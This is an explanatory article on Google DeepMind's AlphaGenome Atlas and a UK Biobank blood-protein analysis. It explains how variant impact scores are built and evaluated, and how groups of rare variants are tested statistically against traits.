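# The UK Biobank Analysis Published with Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome Atlas

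## Why rare non-coding variants are hard to link to traits

AlphaGenome Atlas is a database of computer predictions about human DNA. It covers about 9 billion single-nucleotide variants, which are all the possible substitutions of a single DNA letter in the genome. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released it on 8 September 2026, after several outside scientists tried it on their own genetic data. One of them was Gareth Hawkes, a Medical Research Council fellow at the University of Exeter. He works with UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million British volunteers.

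When Hawkes used the predictions to choose which rare variants to test against blood protein levels, he found 22% more associations than in the same analysis without the Atlas, according to Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions for the effect of all 9 billion...*. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) reports that he then tested body mass index (weight relative to height) using only the 1% of non-coding variants with the highest predicted impact, and identified 19 regions of the genome.

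In the University of Exeter's *Exeter researcher pioneers AlphaGenome Atlas, identifying genetic regions that could link to disease*, Hawkes compares the problem to finding a needle in a haystack. Most rare variants have no noticeable effect, and the few that matter are hard to find among them. Following one variant from the DNA to the statistics shows why.

### From a DNA letter to a protein

DNA is a long molecule made of four kinds of chemical unit, written as A, C, G and T. Kohli and Avsec (2026), in *AlphaGenome Atlas*, put the human genome at about 3 billion letter pairs. Each position could change to any of three other letters, so there are about 9 billion possible single-letter changes. Everyone has two copies of nearly all of this sequence, one from each parent.

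A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell uses to make a protein. The cell first copies the gene into RNA, a related molecule. It then cuts out segments called introns and joins the remaining segments, called exons, in a process known as splicing. The cell then reads the joined RNA three letters at a time to build the protein. The letters that specify proteins make up about 2% of the genome. The rest is non-coding DNA, which consists of introns, the untranslated regions (UTRs) at the two ends of a gene's RNA, and the long stretches between genes.

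Some of this non-coding DNA regulates genes, controlling how much of a protein each type of cell makes and when. Proteins called transcription factors attach to short sequences near the start of a gene (its promoter) or further away (its enhancers) and turn the gene's activity up or down.

In an invented example, gene Q encodes a protein that liver cells release into the blood. Nearly everyone has a G two thousand letters before the gene starts, but a few people have an A there on one of their two copies of the chromosome. The G is part of a short sequence where a transcription factor attaches. The factor attaches less well when the G is replaced by an A, so liver cells make fewer RNA copies of gene Q. These people have less of the protein in their blood, though the protein itself is normal.

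*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (2026) covers mutations before, inside and after the gene *TAL1* in T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, a blood cancer. None of them alters the *TAL1* protein, but they all raise the gene's activity, in some cases by creating a new enhancer.

Geneticists can often work out the damage a coding variant does from the sequence alone, because they know which three letters stand for which protein building block, and which ones end the protein early. Regulation has no comparably simple code, and even the direction of a non-coding variant's effect is hard to guess. In the Exeter group's earlier study of blood proteins, *Whole-genome sequencing analysis identifies rare, large-effect noncoding variants...*, Hawkes, Chundru and colleagues (2025) found that 86% of the rare coding variants they detected lowered the protein's level, compared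 with 65% of the rare non-coding variants.

### Frequency and linkage disequilibrium

A variant's minor allele frequency is the share of chromosomes in a population that carry the less common version. Fifty thousand people have 100,000 copies of the chromosome with gene Q. If eight of them each carry one copy with the less common letter, A, the frequency is 8 in 100,000, or 0.008%. When the Exeter group tests rare variants together in the protein data, it includes only those with a frequency below 0.1%, or fewer than 100 copies in a group of this size.

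A new mutation arises on one chromosome, near letters that chromosome already has. Parents pass chromosomes on in long blocks, so nearby letters tend to stay together for many generations. If the A first appeared next to a common variant, such as a T that 20% of chromosomes have, all eight carriers of the A may have the T beside it. This correlation between nearby variants is called linkage disequilibrium.

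When variants on the same block of DNA are inherited together, it is hard to tell which one is responsible for a trait. If a T at one position lowers protein Q, carriers of an A elsewhere on the block will have low protein levels even if the A does nothing. A rare coding variant on the block can cause the same confusion. Hawkes and colleagues call it "extremely difficult" to tell whether a coding signal drives a non-coding one or the reverse. To be cautious, they adjusted their tests of grouped non-coding variants for common variants affecting the protein and for every coding variant in its gene. *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, by Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues, also lists this problem among the reasons for predicting effects from sequence.

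One might hope to turn linkage disequilibrium to advantage and use the T as a stand-in for the A. For common variants this works well, and much of genetics has relied on it. For rare variants it mostly fails. Geneticists measure the correlation between two variants as *r*², which runs from 0 to 1. If every copy of a rare variant with frequency *p* sits beside a common variant with frequency *q*, then

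$$r^2 = \frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}.$$

With *p* = 0.00008 and *q* = 0.2, *r*² is about 0.0003, because only eight of the 20,000 chromosomes with the T also have the A. A study therefore has to read the A directly to find its effect.

### Testing one variant at a time

The standard way to connect variants to a trait is a genome-wide association study. For each variant, researchers count how many copies each participant has (0, 1 or 2) and fit a line:

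$$y_i = \alpha + \beta g_i + \text{covariates} + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here *y* is the trait, *g* is the number of copies and β is the average difference in the trait per copy. The covariates are factors such as age, sex and ancestry. The researchers then calculate a *P* value, the probability of getting an estimate of β at least this far from zero if the variant had no effect. They repeat this for millions of variants.

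Testing so many variants requires a strict significance threshold. At a p-value threshold of 0.05, testing a million variants with no effect on a trait would produce about 50,000 false findings. Genome-wide association studies usually use 5 × 10⁻⁸. Hawkes and colleagues tested far more variants than usual, including very rare ones, and used simulations to set their threshold at 2.95 × 10⁻¹⁰.

What this means for a rare variant depends on how precisely the study can estimate β. If the trait is in standard deviations (SD, the usual unit for its spread across people), the standard error of β is roughly

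$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2Np(1-p)}},$$

where *N* is the number of participants. For a rare variant, 2*Np* is just the number of copies in the study. An estimate has to be about 6.3 standard errors from zero to pass the Exeter threshold. In 50,000 people, that gives the following effects at which a variant has an even chance of detection.

| Copies of the variant | Minor allele frequency | Standard error (SD) | Effect needed (SD) |
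|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20% | 0.008 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 0.03% | 0.18 | 1.15 |
| 8 | 0.008% | 0.35 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.001% | 1 | 6.3 |

The hypothetical variant A, with eight carriers, would have to shift the level of protein Q by more than two standard deviations to be detected, which is a very large effect. The eight carriers also differ from the average for many other reasons, and in such a small group those differences do not cancel out.

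Single-variant tests still find some rare non-coding variants. Hawkes and colleagues found 604 such associations (counting variants below 1% as rare), with an average effect of 1.15 SD and a median of 0.86 SD. These figures include only variants that passed the threshold, so they probably overstate the typical effect of rare non-coding variants. The study did not individually test variants with fewer than five copies.

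Researchers can instead test rare variants in groups, which pools the carriers of different variants. In the same study, 357 groups of rare non-coding variants showed an independent association with a protein, and 74 of those groups contained no variant that passed the threshold alone. But grouping helps only if enough of the variants affect the protein. Each variant that has no effect adds carriers with ordinary protein levels, which dilutes the signal. Google DeepMind calls this statistical "background noise", and predicted variant effects might reduce this part of the problem.

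### UK Biobank

Finding rare variants requires sequencing the whole genomes of a very large number of people. UK Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010. It sent about 9.2 million invitations to people living within 40 km of one of 22 assessment centres, and 502,625 attended, a response rate of 5.5%, according to *Neurodegenerative disease in C9orf72 repeat expansion carriers*. Participants answered questionnaires, had physical measurements taken, gave blood, urine and saliva, and agreed to let researchers follow their hospital and death records.

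The genetic data arrived in stages. UK Biobank's *Genetic data* lists about 850,000 variants measured directly and more than 90 million imputed, or inferred statistically. Imputation relies on linkage disequilibrium, so it works much better for common variants than for rare ones. Exome sequencing, which came next, reads the coding 2% of the genome letter by letter and leaves out nearly all the rest.

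Whole-genome sequencing closed most of that gap. *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants* (Carss, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2025) reported about 1.5 billion variants, nearly 19 times as many as in the imputed data and more than 40 times as many as in the exomes. The sequencing read each position about 32 times on average. The exomes had missed many variants even right beside the coding sequence, including 69% of those in the untranslated region at the start of genes and 90% of those in the untranslated region at the end. The cohort is mostly of European ancestry, which limits what the data can show about people of other ancestries.

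Whole-genome sequencing helped most with rare variants. Carss and colleagues ran single-variant tests on hundreds of traits in participants of European ancestry. Of the associations with variants below 0.01% frequency, 86% were new relative to the imputed data, compared with only 2% for variants above 10% frequency.

A larger cohort would include more carriers of each known variant, but it would also add new variants. When Carss and colleagues counted variants in random subsets of increasing size, the number of common variants stopped growing early, while the number of the rarest was still rising substantially at 490,000 people. There will always be variants with only a handful of carriers, so researchers would still need to decide which ones to test together.

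Sequencing also misses some variants. Hawkes and colleagues noticed that the proteins with the largest number of apparently independent signals often had poor sequencing coverage over their genes. CD177, for example, had 49 such signals and almost no coverage in part of its gene. The sequencing had probably missed the variant responsible, so that many nearby variants each reflected part of its effect. After the group removed proteins with this kind of problem, 1,026 of 2,891 remained.

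### Why blood proteins come first

The protein data cover a much smaller group. The UK Biobank Pharma Proteomics Project used Olink assays to measure about 2,900 proteins in blood from roughly 54,000 participants, and researchers got access to the data in 2023. The "more than 54,000" in the Atlas announcement refers to this group. A given test may not include all of them. The main analysis in the 2025 Exeter paper used the 46,362 participants with inferred European ancestry.

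Three teams had already searched these data for protein quantitative trait loci (pQTLs), variants associated with the level of a protein. According to Hawkes and colleagues, Sun and colleagues used imputed variants and found 14,287 pQTLs. Dhindsa and colleagues used exomes and found 5,433, along with 1,962 links between genes and proteins from grouped coding variants. Eldjarn and colleagues used variants imputed from 150,119 whole genomes and found 30,062. The Exeter paper instead used whole-genome sequences for everyone with protein measurements, which made it possible to study very rare non-coding variants.

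Protein levels suit this kind of search because few steps separate the variant from the trait. The A in front of gene Q changes how much RNA the liver makes, and that changes how much protein Q is in the blood. An effect on body mass index would have to pass through appetite, metabolism and behaviour, which have thousands of other influences. Effects on proteins can therefore be large enough to detect in small samples. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of the cardiometabolic proteome* (2020) reports 131 independent associations in 1,328 people, all of which were replicated in a second group of 1,605.

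Hawkes, Beaumont and colleagues (2024) needed a far larger sample to study height, a more complex trait, in *Whole-genome sequencing in 333,100 individuals...*. The 2025 protein paper groups this study with whole-genome studies of blood lipids and blood pressure that found few new signals, possibly because even these samples were too small.

Studying a protein also narrows the search for variants. The Exeter group searched only within a million letters on either side of the gene that encodes each protein, because variants that act directly on a gene tend to lie near it. This region is roughly 2 million of the genome's 3 billion letters, so each protein requires fewer tests, and any associated variant already has a plausible gene to act on.

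Blood proteins have drawbacks too. Their levels may barely reflect a change that affects a gene only in the brain. The Olink assays also detect proteins with antibodies, so a coding variant that alters a protein's shape can make the protein look less abundant when its amount is the same. Non-coding variants usually don't change the protein's shape, so this should matter less for them unless they tend to be inherited with a coding variant that does. Hawkes and colleagues found that none of their 604 rare non-coding variants had even a weak correlation (*r*² of 0.1 or more) with a coding variant.

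In January 2025 UK Biobank announced a study of up to 5,400 proteins in 600,000 samples, starting with 300,000 of them. According to a later interview in Technology Networks, matching money from the UK government would extend the measurements to all 500,000 participants, about nine times as many people as in the present data. At the same frequency, the invented variant A would have about 80 carriers in that group, and it would have an even chance of being detected on its own if its effect were roughly 0.7 SD.

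## How the Atlas turns a DNA change into a score

Researchers could find variant A, the invented change in front of gene Q, by waiting for a study with more carriers. They could also estimate beforehand whether the change is likely to matter, and test it only alongside other promising variants. The Atlas supports this second approach in two stages. First, AlphaGenome, a large model of DNA, predicts what a change does inside cells. A much smaller model then combines those predictions with other evidence into one number, the AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score.

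### What AlphaGenome predicts

AlphaGenome takes about a million letters of DNA as input and predicts the results of laboratory experiments on that DNA. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* lists 5,930 outputs, or tracks, for human DNA. Each track is one kind of measurement in one tissue or cell type. One might predict how much RNA liver cells make from each part of the sequence, and another how strongly a particular transcription factor attaches to each part. The most detailed tracks have a value for every letter.

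The long input lets the model account for distant enhancers. In 465 of 471 enhancer–gene pairs confirmed by experiments, the enhancer and gene were within a million letters of each other.

Google DeepMind trained several copies of the model on measurements from human and mouse cells, using each species' reference genome as the input. The team then trained a single student model to reproduce the predictions of these teacher models for DNA with random mutations added. A student trained without the random mutations was worse at predicting the effects of variants.

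AlphaGenome learned how sequence relates to activity from differences between places in the genome, not from people who differ at one letter. Applying those patterns to a sequence with one letter changed is an extrapolation, and the only way to know how well it works is to compare the predictions with measured effects.

The student model takes less than a second per variant on a high-end Nvidia chip. At a full second each, scoring the 9 billion possible single-letter changes would take one chip about 285 years. Google DeepMind has done this calculation once and stored the results. According to Agentpedia's *AlphaGenome Atlas: Complete Guide* (2026), the Atlas also covers more than 100 million short insertions and deletions found in large genetic databases.

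### Comparing the two sequences

To score a variant that replaces the usual G with an A, AlphaGenome makes two sets of predictions for the million letters around it, one with the G and one with the A. The rest of the sequence stays the same, so any difference between the two sets comes from the variant.

Each prediction is a long row of values, and the next step is to reduce each pair of rows to one number. Google DeepMind's *How variant scoring works*, which now describes the successor model AlphaGenome 2, gives the rules. For chromatin accessibility, meaning how open the DNA is to proteins that might attach to it, the software adds up the predicted signal in a window of 501 letters centred on the variant. It then calculates

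$$\text{score} = \log_2\frac{S_{\text{altered}}+1}{S_{\text{reference}}+1}.$$

Suppose the signal in liver cells adds up to 299 with the G and 149 with the A. The software adds 1 to each total and calculates the score as log₂(150/300), or −1, so the variant halves the predicted accessibility. For gene expression, the software instead averages the predicted RNA over a gene's exons for each version and compares the logarithms of the two averages. The sign of both scores shows whether the variant raises or lowers the prediction. The splicing scores have no sign because they record only the size of the largest change at any splice site in the gene.

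Every track gets its own score, and some tracks get a separate score for each nearby gene. Switzerland Omics (2026), in a technical review of the Atlas manuscript, puts the average at about 27,000 scores per variant. Roughly 15,000 of these measure the change between the two predicted signals, and the other 12,000 or so are active-allele scores, which record the higher of the two. Active-allele scores help distinguish a variant that halves a strong signal from one that halves a signal so faint that the region probably does little in that tissue, because a ratio can look the same in both cases.

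For example, people with a C instead of an A at one position on chromosome 22 tend to make less RNA from the gene *APOL4*, and AlphaGenome also predicted a decrease. The researchers altered the surrounding letters one by one in the model. The results suggested that the decrease occurs because the variant disrupts a short sequence that marks where an intron begins, so the cell splices the RNA incorrectly.

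The model does less well at predicting the size of an effect. The AlphaGenome researchers compared its predictions with 17,675 measured effects of variants on gene expression. The rank correlation was 0.50 when they took direction into account, but only 0.10 when they compared sizes alone. AlphaGenome was often right about whether a variant raised or lowered expression, but its predictions gave little indication of which variants had the larger effects, which matters because the Atlas ranks variants by impact.

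This test included only variants that already had good evidence of an effect, but the Atlas has to separate variants that have effects from the many that have none. In a test of that task, AlphaGenome's expression scores reached 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The figure rose to 0.75 when the researchers trained a second model to combine several types of prediction. The AVI score uses the same strategy with more kinds of evidence.

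The paper lists other weaknesses, including enhancers more than 100,000 letters from their gene and effects that occur in only some cell types.

### The 18 inputs to the AVI score

A researcher sorting a million variants cannot look through 27,000 numbers for each one. Google DeepMind therefore condensed AlphaGenome's predictions into ten features, one per type of measurement, and added eight inputs from other sources.

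| Input | Number of inputs | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| DNase-seq and ATAC-seq | 2 | How accessible the DNA is |
| Transcription-factor ChIP-seq | 1 | Where transcription factors attach |
| Histone ChIP-seq | 1 | Chemical marks on the proteins that DNA wraps around |
| CAGE and PRO-cap | 2 | Where cells start copying DNA into RNA, and how often |
| RNA-seq | 1 | How much RNA cells make from a gene |
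| Splicing | 1 | How cells cut and join the RNA |
| Polyadenylation | 1 | Where the RNA ends |
| Contact maps | 1 | Which parts of the DNA touch when it folds |
| AlphaMissense | 1 | Damage from swapping one protein building block for another |
| Protein-disruption flags | 3 | An early stop or shifted reading frame, a lost start, a lost stop |
| Conservation | 2 | How little the DNA has changed across mammals |
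| Insertion and deletion flags | 2 | Whether the variant adds or removes letters |

AlphaMissense is an earlier Google DeepMind model for missense variants, which are single-letter changes that replace one amino acid in a protein with another. The three flags cover more drastic changes to a protein, such as a shifted reading frame, which happens when an insertion or deletion changes how the DNA letters are grouped into threes.

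The conservation measures instead rely on comparisons between species. If nearly all mammals have the same letter at a position, mutations there have probably tended to harm the animals that had them. Conservation can suggest that a position is important, but not what it does. It also misses regulatory sequences that evolved recently.

Variant A lies outside the coding sequence and neither adds nor removes letters, so the four protein inputs and the last two flags do not apply to it. Its score depends on the ten AlphaGenome features and the two conservation measures.

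Condensing the predictions also loses information about tissues. The ten features have no separate entries for liver and brain, so the AVI score cannot show that variant A acts in the liver. A researcher who wants to know which tissue a variant acts in has to check the underlying predictions.

### How the formula combines them

The formula puts the 16 biological inputs in a list, *x*, and the insertion and deletion flags in a second list, *v*. In slightly simplified notation, each model calculates

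$$\text{raw score} = \underbrace{w(x,v)\cdot x + b(x,v)}_{\text{variant-specific term}} + \underbrace{w_0\cdot x + b_0}_{\text{global term}} + \underbrace{o(v)}_{\text{insertion/deletion offset}}.$$

The global term is a weighted sum. Each input's weight in *w*₀ is the same for every variant in the genome, and *b*₀ is a constant.

The variant-specific term is also a weighted sum of the same 16 inputs, but a small neural network computes a separate set of weights and a constant from each variant's inputs. These weights cannot be negative. The final term adjusts the score of insertions and deletions.

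An invented example with two inputs shows how variant-specific weights affect the score. Suppose variant A has a predicted change in transcription-factor binding of 2 and a conservation value of 0.5. With global weights of 0.3 and 0.4 and a constant of −1, the global term is 0.6 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.2. If the network gives this variant weights of 0.5 and 0.2 and a constant of 0.1, the variant-specific term is 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. The raw score is the sum of the two terms, −0.2 + 1.2 = 1.0.

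A second variant has the same change in binding but a conservation value of zero. The network might give binding a weight of only 0.1, because a binding change at an unconserved position matters less often. The global term is then −0.4 and the variant-specific term is 0.3, so the raw score is −0.1. Most of the drop from the first variant's score comes from the lower weight on binding. In a formula with only fixed weights, binding would add the same amount to both scores.

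Google DeepMind trained many versions of this model with different settings and selected six. The raw AVI score is the average of the six versions' results. The networks that generate the weights are tiny by current standards, with two layers of 16 or 32 units each.

### Feature attributions

The Atlas also uses a method called SHAP to break each AVI score down into 18 contributions, one per input. SHAP estimates how much each input changes the score, on average, when added to different combinations of the other inputs. The contributions add up to the difference between the variant's score and a baseline. Two variants with the same score may have different breakdowns, with splicing contributing most to one and conservation to the other.

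Attributions explain the model's calculation, which may not match what happens in a cell. Researchers at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts, had a chance to check one attribution when they used the AVI score to look for overlooked variants in people with undiagnosed rare diseases. They found a variant in *DNM1*, a gene strongly linked to severe childhood epilepsy. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGenome predicted that the variant creates a faulty splice site and lengthens the protein.

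The researchers then tested 796 variants across 265 letters of *DNM1* in five cell lines and measured the splicing directly. Switzerland Omics report that the splicing part of the AVI score identified the disruptive variants with an accuracy of 0.943 out of 1. The attribution was reliable in this gene, at least, but SpliceAI and Pangolin, two older tools that predict only splicing, did almost as well, scoring 0.940 and 0.939.

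### Training on frequency instead of disease

Any model like this needs examples of variants that matter and variants that do not. Doctors have classified relatively few non-coding variants, so Google DeepMind used how common each variant is as a substitute for a doctor's classification. The examples came from gnomAD, a public database of variants from hundreds of thousands of people, which overlaps with UK Biobank.

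The training labels were based on each variant's filtering allele frequency in gnomAD, a deliberately cautious, low-end estimate of the variant's frequency in the ancestry group where it is most common. Variants with a filtering allele frequency below 0.1% were labelled "proxy impactful", and more common variants, up to 99.9%, were labelled "proxy neutral".

Natural selection tends to keep a variant rare, or remove it, if it makes its carriers less likely to survive and have children. A variant that has reached 5% of chromosomes has passed through many generations, so it is unlikely to be very harmful. The rare group should therefore contain a larger share of damaging variants than the common group, and a model that learns to tell the groups apart should learn some of the features of damaging variants.

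Rarity also depends on how often a mutation happens. A C followed by a G turns into a T far more often than most other changes occur, so the same harmless variant can arise independently in many families and become fairly common. Without a correction, the model could do well just by recognising which changes are frequent mutations. Google DeepMind balanced the two groups within 96 categories, each defined by the type of change and the letters on either side. (There are six types of change if both DNA strands count as one, and 16 possible pairs of neighbours.)

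Even so, most variants in the "proxy impactful" group are probably harmless and are rare only because they arose recently. Suppose that 5% of the rare variants and none of the common ones are harmful, and that the training set contains equal numbers of each. A perfect model would give every harmful variant a 100% chance of belonging to the rare group. It would give every harmless variant a 49% chance, because 95 out of every 195 harmless variants in the training set are rare. The model would correctly rank all the harmful variants on top, but 49% would be far too high as an estimate of the chance that any of the other variants is harmful.

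Frequency is also a poor guide to effects that natural selection barely acts on. Variant A could halve the level of protein Q without changing how many children its carriers have. Selection would not stop it from becoming common, even though researchers studying blood proteins would want to find it. Many variants that contribute to diseases of old age can become common for the same reason.

Some harmful variants are common because they also have a benefit. The variant that causes sickle-cell disease in people with two copies protects people with one copy against malaria, and it is common in parts of Africa. It would count as neutral if judged by its frequency.

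A variant may also look rare in gnomAD even though it is common in a population that the database has hardly sampled. Taking the highest frequency across ancestry groups helps only if that population is among them. Hoffing, Zeiberg and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern in *Ancestry-specific performance of variant effect predictors in clinical variant classification*, where they note that the data used to train or calibrate most variant predictors may not be representative enough.

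Switzerland Omics calls the 0.1% threshold pragmatic but "somewhat arbitrary", since frequency is continuous. The Exeter group uses the same limit for rare variants in the protein data, so nearly all the variants in that analysis would fall in the "proxy impactful" group. Because variants in this group share the same label, any useful ranking among them has to come from the 18 inputs.

### Reading the scale

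Raw scores have no natural unit, so Google DeepMind converts them into ranks:

$$\text{AVI} = -10\log_{10}(\text{share of variants that score at least as high}).$$

A variant in the top 10% scores at least 10, because −10 × log₁₀(0.1) is 10. The top 1% score at least 20, and the top 0.1% at least 30. Of the 9 billion possible variants, about 900 million score at least 10, 90 million at least 20 and 9 million at least 30.

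The number of variants at each score is fixed in advance, so 90 million would score at least 20 regardless of how many of them cause disease. A score of 20 does not mean a 99% chance of harm, and a variant with a score of 30 is not 1.5 times as dangerous as one with a score of 20.

A typical person's genome has about 4 million single-letter differences from the reference genome. If these were a random sample of all possible variants, about 40,000 of them would score 20 or more. Natural selection removes damaging variants, so the real number should be lower, but even a tenth of that would leave a healthy person with 4,000 high-scoring variants.

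The ranking also covers coding and non-coding variants together. If many coding variants score highly, they take up places in the top 1%, so fewer than 1% of non-coding variants reach 20. Researchers who use the score as a filter, as the Exeter group did, may need a lower cut-off if they want the top 1% of non-coding variants.

Public descriptions of the score have been looser. The University of Exeter told readers that the higher the number, "the more likely it is that the variant causes disease". Zitnik Lab's *Alphagenome Tools*, a software guide from a Harvard research group, calls AVI a "pathogenicity-style number". Both descriptions are reasonable as rough guides, because damaging variants tend to rank higher. But the score does not account for which disease a gene is involved in, or whether a person needs one altered copy or two to become ill. A variant can rank near the top because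 it greatly changes a protein's level, and that change may be harmless or even helpful. Google DeepMind's *FAQs* state that users must not base clinical decisions on Atlas scores.

### How well the score finds known disease variants

Google DeepMind tested the score on ClinVar, a public database in which laboratories and clinicians record whether they consider a variant pathogenic (disease-causing) or benign. A good score should rank pathogenic variants above benign ones.

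The test used the area under the precision–recall curve. At each point in the ranked list, recall is the share of all pathogenic variants found so far, and precision is the share of the variants so far that are pathogenic. The area is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of pathogenic variants in the test. That share differs between categories, so scores in different rows below can't be compared. The figures come from the Atlas manuscript, as summarised in Agentpedia's guide.

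| Type of variant | AVI | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| In an intron | 0.76 | 0.44 (GPN-Star-V) |
| Coding, but with no change to the protein's sequence | 0.57 | 0.35 (CADD) |
| In the untranslated region at the end of a gene | 0.50 | 0.18 (GPN-Star-M) |
| Protein-altering | 0.90 | 0.86 (GPN-Star-V) |
| In the untranslated region at the start of a gene | 0.26 | 0.27 (GPN-Star-V) |

GPN-Star is a family of models that compare genomes across species, and CADD is an older score that combines many kinds of annotation. AVI leads by a wide margin in three categories and by a small one for protein-altering variants. It is very slightly behind in the untranslated region at the start of genes, where neither score does well. One possible reason is that variants there can change how efficiently a cell makes protein from its RNA, which none of AlphaGenome's tracks measure.

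The large lead in introns needs careful interpretation because pathogenic variants there cluster near the edges of exons, where they disrupt splicing. A tool could score well by recognising those edges and little else. In *Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions*, Lu, Lin and Brandes (2026) found that uneven distributions of this kind make recent genome-wide models look more accurate than they are.

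Specialised splicing tools are also harder to beat than general-purpose scores. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* reports a separate ClinVar test in which AlphaGenome's splicing score beat the splicing tool Pangolin by only 0.66 to 0.64 for variants further from splice sites and 0.57 to 0.55 for those close by. In a laboratory test of splicing, Pangolin scored higher, at 0.54 to AlphaGenome's 0.51. Much of AVI's advantage over general-purpose scores in introns may therefore come from predicting splicing well, which other tools could already do.

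Testing AVI on ClinVar also has a circularity problem, because clinicians often treat a high population frequency as evidence that a variant is benign, and AVI learned from population frequency. Switzerland Omics point out that some circularity can remain even if no variant appears in both the training and test data. Experiments avoid this problem, and AVI had the highest correlation with the results in eight of ten screens in which researchers edited the DNA of living cells and measured the effects.

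All five ClinVar categories in the table consist of variants inside genes. Variant A, two thousand letters before gene Q begins, would not be in any of them.

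## How groups of rare variants are tested against a trait

An AVI score can help researchers choose variants, but they need measurements from people to show whether those variants affect a trait. Variant A has too few carriers in the protein data to test alone, so researchers would test it together with other rare variants near gene Q, which geneticists call an aggregate test. A mask is the rule that decides which variants go into the group. For example, one mask might include every variant rarer than 0.1% in the 5,000 letters before gene Q.

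According to Switzerland Omics, the researchers behind the Atlas analysis used four aggregate tests: burden, SKAT, ACAT-V and ACAT-O. All four build on a score for each variant *j*:

$$S_j = \sum_i g_{ij}\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i).$$

Here *g* is the number of copies person *i* has, *y* is the trait and *ŷ* is the value expected from age, sex and other covariates alone. Non-carriers have a *g* of zero, so the score is the sum of the carriers' differences from their expected values. If four carriers have protein levels 1.5, 2.0, 1.2 and 2.1 SD below expectation, the score is −6.8.

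### The burden test

A burden test adds up each person's rare variants and treats the total as if it were a single variant:

$$B_i = \sum_j w_j g_{ij}, \qquad y_i = \alpha + \beta B_i + \text{covariates} + \varepsilon_i.$$

The weights *w* can give some variants more influence than others. As *Analysis of Rare, Exonic Variation amongst Subjects with Autism Spectrum Disorders* points out, the single β means that every variant in the group has to have the same direction and size of effect, apart from the weights. With equal weights and a trait whose variance is 1, the result is roughly

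$$z = \frac{\sum_j S_j}{\sqrt{C}},$$

where *C* is the total number of carriers in the group and *z* is the number of standard errors from zero.

The test works best when most of the variants push the trait the same way. Effects in opposite directions cancel out, so two variants with scores of −6.8 and +6.8 sum to zero. This could well happen in non-coding DNA, where about a third of the rare variants in the earlier protein study raised the protein's level. In *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals*, Hawkes, Wright and colleagues (2026) found that height was associated with rare variants in the untranslated region at the start of the gene *FGF18*. The variants' estimated individual effects ranged from 2.9 cm shorter to 6.7 cm taller.

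### SKAT

The sequence kernel association test, or SKAT, avoids this cancellation by squaring the scores before adding them:

$$Q = \sum_j w_j^2 S_j^2.$$

Scores of −6.8 and +6.8 now contribute 46 each. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Rare Variant Association Testing for Sequencing Data*, derived the test by treating the variants' effects as random draws with an average of zero and testing whether their spread is also zero. The test loses some power when the effects all point the same way, because *Q* does not use that agreement.

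Wu and colleagues suggested weights that favour rarer variants, on the theory that these tend to have larger effects. Their usual choice for a variant of frequency *p* is

$$w = 25(1-p)^{24}.$$

The formula gives a weight of 7.3 at a frequency of 5%, 19.6 at 1% and 24.4 at 0.1%. The weight can never exceed 25, so variants below 0.1% all get nearly the same weight. Identifying the important ones requires other information, such as a prediction from the DNA sequence.

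### ACAT-V and ACAT-O

SKAT can also miss a signal when only a few variants in a large group have any effect. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ACAT*, developed the aggregated Cauchy association test for this situation. Their variant-level version, ACAT-V, combines the *P* values of individual variants:

$$T = \sum_j w_j \tan\big((0.5 - p_j)\pi\big), \qquad P \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{T}{\sum_j w_j}\right).$$

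In these two formulas *p* is a *P* value, not a frequency. The tangent is zero for a *P* value of 0.5 and grows very large as the *P* value approaches zero, so the smallest few *P* values contribute most of the sum. Suppose a group has ten equally weighted variants, nine with a *P* value of 0.5 and one with 10⁻¹⁰. The combined *P* value is about 10⁻⁹, so the nine uninformative variants raise it only tenfold.

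If all ten variants instead have a *P* value of 0.01, ACAT-V returns 0.01, the same as it would for one such variant. A burden test would give a much smaller *P* value, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, if the variants had equal numbers of carriers and acted in the same direction.

Individual *P* values are unreliable for variants with only a few carriers. ACAT-V therefore pools all the variants with fewer than ten copies into one burden test and combines that result with the *P* values of the more common variants. The standard weights are also larger for variants with more copies, so a rare variant with 80 copies gets about eight times the weight of one with 10.

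Pooling rare variants does not help much when there are very few copies of them in the sample. *Application of the STAAR framework in detecting rare variant associations*, a study of Alzheimer's disease and related dementias, describes a suggestive ACAT-V signal from three variants with 14 copies in total. The signal came mainly from a variant with a single carrier, who was cognitively healthy.

ACAT-O combines whole tests in place of single variants. Liu and colleagues ran burden, SKAT and ACAT-V with two sets of weights each and averaged the six transformed *P* values:

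$$T_O = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\tan\big((0.5-p_k)\pi\big).$$

If one test gives a very small *P* value and the other five show no evidence of association, the combined value is about six times the smallest. The six tests are strongly correlated because they use the same people. Correlation would normally complicate the calculation, but very small *P* values from this formula are accurate even when the tests are correlated. The tests included vary between studies. For example, *Association Analysis of Mitochondrial Heteroplasmic Variants and Cardiometabolic Traits* uses an ACAT-O that combines only one burden test and one SKAT.

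### How the tests compare

Liu and colleagues simulated traits using regions of 4,000 DNA letters and up to 10,000 people. They varied how many of the variants had an effect and whether the effects were in the same direction. The most powerful of the three basic tests is listed below.

| Share of variants with an effect | Effects in one direction | Effects in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | ACAT-V | ACAT-V |
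| 20% | ACAT-V | ACAT-V |
| 50% | Burden | SKAT |

ACAT-O was the best test or close to it in every case. The simulated variants had frequencies up to 5%, so many had far more carriers than the variants in the protein analysis. ACAT-V should have a smaller advantage when it pools most variants into a burden test.

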